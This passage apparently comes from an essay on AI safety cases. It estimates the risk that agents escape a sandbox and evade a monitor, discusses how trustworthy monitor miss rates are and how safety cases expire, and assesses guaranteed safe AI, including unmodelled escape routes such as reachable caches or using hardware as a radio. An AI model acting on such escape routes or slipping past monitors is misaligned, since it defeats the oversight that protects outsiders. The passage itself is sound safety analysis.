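To see where theory would fit, suppose a developer claims that a training run is very unlikely to harm outsiders. The developer might estimate a 10% chance that agents try to escape, a 1% chance that they find a gap, and a 5% chance that the monitor misses them. If these are independent, the overall risk is one in 20,000. But an agent clever enough to find the gap may also be clever enough to avoid the monitor. If every agent that finds the gap also avoids the monitor, the risk is one in 1,000.

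Each estimate also comes from earlier systems or settings. Suppose the developer measured the monitor's 5% miss rate on old transcripts, and new transcripts differ from them as much as in the probe example. The domain-adaptation bound then allows a miss rate of up to 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.47, or 47%. If the other estimates are unchanged and still independent, the overall risk is at most about one in 2,100. A bound that is useless on its own can therefore still be useful when other safeguards don't depend on it.

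ARC's methods, if they worked on large models, could support another part of the argument by estimating the chance of an escape attempt too rare to appear in tests. The world-model theorems give developers a reason not to assume that an agent lacks a model of its sandbox if it succeeds at many tasks that depend on how the sandbox works.

None of these results yet justifies extrapolating from a smaller run to a larger one. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it assessed models' behaviour and its safeguards in smaller-scale training and evaluations. This evidence is worth collecting, but without a theory of how behaviour changes with scale, OpenAI has to rely on judgement to decide how far it applies to the larger run.

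A safety case also needs to state when it expires. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported in December 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, the exponential of the loss. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A system could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new safety case.

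In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He is also uneasy about enumerating risks. His unease seems justified, because a list of risks is complete only if its writers have thought of everything a more capable system might do.

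### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of argument, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification. The proof might show, for example, that according to the world model, the chance of a violation is below one in a million.

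The main advantage is that developers may not have to understand the AI that proposes an action. The verifier can check the proposed plan or a simple control program instead of billions of weights. A valid proof holds whether an honest or a deceptive system wrote it, and it covers every situation in the world model, including untested ones. This could be very useful for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as controlling a power supply within fixed limits.

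The proposal also assumes that the world model includes everything relevant, the specification captures what people mean by harm, the verifier is correct and fast enough, and nothing unverified can act. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, a proof that the risk is below one in a million only bounds the overall risk at just over 1%. Supporters can make the world model more cautious by including a range of possibilities instead of one prediction, but this makes proofs harder and may rule out useful actions.

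Some omissions will be ordinary mistakes. A proof that a sandbox's firewall blocks all internet traffic is little help if the network model leaves out a cache that agents can reach. OpenAI's guidelines list such caches among the services developers should attack in advance. Other omissions may involve physical effects that nobody anticipated, as with Bird and Layzell's oscillator. Soares and Fallenstein ask how anyone could restrict a system to its own hardware and still prevent it from using its motherboard as a radio. A world model can include that possibility only if someone has thought of it.
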